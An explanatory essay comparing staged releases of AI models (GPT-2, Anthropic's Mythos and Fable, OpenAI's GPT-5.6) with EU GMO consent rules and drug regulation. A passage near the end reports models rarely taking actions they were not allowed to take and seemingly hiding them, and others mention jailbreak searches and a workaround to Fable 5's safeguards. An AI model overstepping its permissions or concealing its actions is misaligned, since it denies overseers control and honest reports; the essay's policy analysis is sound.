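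A regulator can refuse only the steps it knows about. Drug trials involve hospitals, funding agencies and statisticians, so a company can hardly run one in secret. An AI developer can train a model without announcing it, and the firms that later adapt or deploy the model may know too little about it to test it properly. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell found no oversight of AI developers comparable to bank supervision, for which US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners. Drug regulation also has gaps. Five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies on the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Large training runs do need data centres, whose operators could report them, but cheaper training would weaken that check. Developers could also move to countries with laxer rules.

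Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation for AI may still be possible despite their own objections, and they point to the history of drug regulation. The US law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but gave it no veto over most new ones. The US began requiring review before marketing in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration, reporting duties and records of incidents, and use what they learn to define the regulated product and standardise tests. Countries could also learn from one another. European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation, but it became stricter over time and did not lower US standards.

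This path also proceeds in steps, but in the opposite order from GMO law. The EU began by requiring consent for every release and allowed lighter procedures once authorities had experience with a type of organism. Carpenter and Ezell would let regulators start with light duties and add a veto when they know enough to use it well. They acknowledge that the worst harms could occur while regulators are still learning and prove hard to reverse. For catastrophic risks, starting with strict rules, as GMO law did, looks safer, but regulators would have to base decisions on tests that nobody has yet shown to be reliable.

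### When steps become a standstill

Critics of the European system object that a product can stall indefinitely between steps. Kenneally and O'Farrell (2025) report that by 2015 the United States had approved more than 100 GM crops with a single engineered trait, while the EU had approved fewer than 40. In 2013, American farmers grew GM crops on over 70 million hectares, while farmers across the EU grew them on less than 0.1 million. An EU approval can cover imported food and feed without allowing cultivation, which helps explain why the gap in planting was so much larger than the gap in approvals.

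ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), from a US think tank that favours innovation, argues that the industry moved most of its assets to the Americas as a result. Europe became the world's largest importer of commodity foods improved through biotechnology, until China overtook it. If that is right, the EU lost the industry and still depended on its products. A country that is cautious about AI could likewise end up using systems that others develop and test.

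These figures are not evidence that testing in stages causes deadlock, since companies also ran confined field trials in the United States, as Aventis did with LL601. The EU and US systems differ more at the final stage. Any EU member state can object to a marketing application, so a crop with good trial results can still fail for lack of political agreement. A staged system for AI could avoid some of this by giving the final decision to a single body, though people who distrust that body would then have less say.

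Defenders of precaution question whether a refusal is a failure. Under the precautionary principle, as Ethics Unwrapped explains, the company has to show that its activity is safe, rather than the public having to show that it is dangerous. The usual justification is that a regulator can approve a delayed product later but cannot recall one that has spread. That argument is weaker where delay causes deaths, as it may with gene drives against malaria.

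Leonelli's *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks* contrasts the ideal of evidence-based regulation, which broadly informs the US approach, with the ideal of socially acceptable risk, which broadly informs the EU's. Rejecting a crop after clean trials ignores the evidence by the American standard, but by the European one, a society may still decide that the benefit does not justify the remaining uncertainty. Much of the argument over the EU's record stems from this disagreement, which more field data would not resolve.

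International rivalry makes it harder for a government to keep refusing a release. Testbiotech (2026), a group critical of genetic engineering, warns that governments may accept the risks of releasing engineered organisms to win a race in AI and biotechnology. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries that drop safety rules to get ahead wrongly assume that their lead will last, that regulation slows innovation and that speed makes them safer. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that pauses for a safety review may therefore be giving up a lead it would soon have lost anyway. But the narrowing gap is also a reason not to rely on one country's veto. If the United States refused to release a system, a Chinese developer might offer something similar about a year later, so the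 refusal would do little more than delay such a system unless both governments applied a similar rule.

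## Staged AI releases compared with the GMO rule

Under the EU's GMO directive, a company needs an authority's consent for each step and must monitor the product once it is on sale. AI developers have released several models in steps without any such law. They chose most of the steps themselves, although by mid-2026 the US government had begun to intervene.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published the weights of only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI watched for misuse and reported no strong evidence of it.

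OpenAI decided on every step alone, and it could not take back any version once people had downloaded it. The delay also gave less time than planned, because in August two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, did not release the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and limited who could use the model. The first step was internal use, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Early signs in training had suggested unusually strong abilities, according to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests. Before wide internal use, the company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had not done for any earlier model.

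Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Anthropic decided to offer the model only to a few partners, although its safety policy did not require this.

The programme began on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extends access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model, Mythos Preview, to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. It intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, which is close to the reasoning behind a small field plot.

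By 22 May, the partners had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating.

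Anthropic had reported about 530 of the serious open-source flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the code, but they had fixed only 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counted 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 were confirmed as fixed. Many of the reports were recent, so a low number of fixes was to be expected, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

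A GMO field trial is supposed to show whether the next step is safe. Glasswing mostly showed how useful the model was and how many flaws the world's software contained. The slow pace of repairs was relevant to the next step, and if anything it was a reason to wait, because attackers could exploit flaws that remained unfixed.

Access nevertheless widened quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that the new participants included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic also wrote in its announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

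A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were robust enough. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new version for vetted partners, but with added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests, for instance about hacking or biology, and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic had worked on the safeguards for months, so it based its decision on more than one week's progress, but no outside body had to agree that they were sufficient.

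Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and it argued that the method exposed nothing specific to Mythos. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

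In August, Anthropic added another way to limit exposure. Customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they could not instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. In October the company introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. It still limits the latest version to vetted organisations, while the public uses Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

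### The government's part in GPT-5.6

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the developers and the government could choose together. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create a mandatory licence or clearance.

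The first test came before the framework was ready, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

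OpenAI complied, and the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wanted to learn whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. The announcement set no result that the preview had to achieve before general release. In it, OpenAI also objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default.

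Accounts differ on who decided that the release could move to its next step. OpenAI said publicly that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo quoted by The Decoder that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran further tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

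OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The decision was formally OpenAI's, but the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks before the preview, which may have made its request hard to refuse. A competent authority under the GMO directive has more formal power than the White House claimed to have, but it must consult the public on a trial and decide within a time limit.

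### The nearest EU rules

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets developers test certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. These include systems for recruitment, education and credit scoring. The developer submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the test as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. A test may last six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions and must have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if it ends the test.

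These rules bind anyone who runs such a test, but nobody has to run one. An AI developer can go straight to the Act's ordinary requirements for selling a high-risk system, whereas a GMO developer is expected to have field data. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, Article 60 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which are in other articles.

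General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT come under different provisions. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists staged access among its examples of safety measures for the most capable models. A developer might begin with vetted users, widen access based on monitoring results, or hold back the weights at first. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, can use it to show that they meet the Act's binding duties on these models. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A signatory must judge the risks acceptable before it proceeds, but it can choose other safety measures instead of staged access.

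| Case or rule | First step | Evidence | Who decides on the next step | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMO directive | Field trial, after contained use | Trial results, risk assessment | Competent authority | Partly; seed and pollen may escape |
| GPT-2 | Weights of the smallest version | Watch for misuse, outside studies | OpenAI | No |
| Mythos and Fable | Internal use, then about 50 partners | Flaws found, tests of safeguards | Anthropic; the US government also intervened | Access can be withdrawn |
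| GPT-5.6 | Preview for about 20 companies | Company and government tests, user feedback | OpenAI, under government pressure | Access can be withdrawn |
| AI Act, Article 60 | Optional real-world test | Test results, incident reports | Authority approves the test, not the later sale | Developer must plan for recall |
| Code of Practice | Vetted users, as one option | Monitoring | Developer | Depends on whether weights are public |

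### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers faster than anyone could clear a crop. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and announced the shutdown the same day. With LL601 rice, years passed before anyone knew a recall was needed. Even after a prompt shutdown, users keep whatever the model has already given them, including any attack code, and competitors may have collected enough of its answers to train their own models.

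Developers usually use a model internally before releasing it to anyone outside. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before Glasswing began. A model in internal use is less confined than a plant in a greenhouse. Anthropic reported rare cases in which its models took actions they were clearly not allowed to take and, more rarely still, seemed to hide them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the 24-hour review an important and overlooked detail. The review was voluntary, and the US framework would not cover internal use, because its 30-day window is tied to release to outside partners.

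AI users also look for weaknesses on purpose, whereas weeds evolve resistance to a herbicide over generations, without anyone planning it. A trial among vetted companies therefore reveals little about how criminals will behave once they have access. Developers can partly make up for this by hiring people to attack the model or by automating the attacks. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Ecologists cannot speed up a field trial in that way. Still, Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's own testers, found the method that led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

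What developers release at one step may differ from what they tested at the previous one. Glasswing's partners spent two months with Mythos Preview, but the public then received a newer model with new safeguards. This raises Carpenter and Ezell's question of when a modified model counts as a new product. Being able to change a model after release is also an advantage. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 within three weeks, while a seed company cannot repair a crop already in the ground. But each repair makes the earlier tests a little less relevant. CAISI dealt with this by testing both the old and new safeguards.

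Evidence about AI arrives much faster than evidence about GM crops. Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations took three years of sowing, while the GPT-5.6 preview took less than two weeks. Developers can also simulate part of a release without exposing anyone to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes taking past ChatGPT conversations, having the new model write the final reply and counting how often that reply broke the rules. Using this method, OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI tested the method on the previous model, whose real rates it knew, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.2.

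The weakness is that those conversations took place with an older model, and people who discover that the new one can do more will ask it for different things. Some harms also take as long to appear as before. High- or critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, and users then had to install the update. The time a crop takes to grow sets a minimum length for a field trial, but nothing similar stops an AI developer from ending a preview as soon as it wants to launch.

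Competition makes a long wait harder to defend. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. GPT-5.6 did not match Mythos Preview in every respect, since it had not produced a complete working attack on the browsers OpenAI tested. Even so, Glasswing's partners had less than three months before a rival model came close. That time was still useful, because later models could not exploit the flaws the partners had repaired.

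Seed companies compete too, but they all need the same consent before planting in the EU. An AI developer that delays a release can't be sure its rivals will also wait. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most capable models. A US law of that kind would remove some of the pressure to release early, though it would not bind developers elsewhere.
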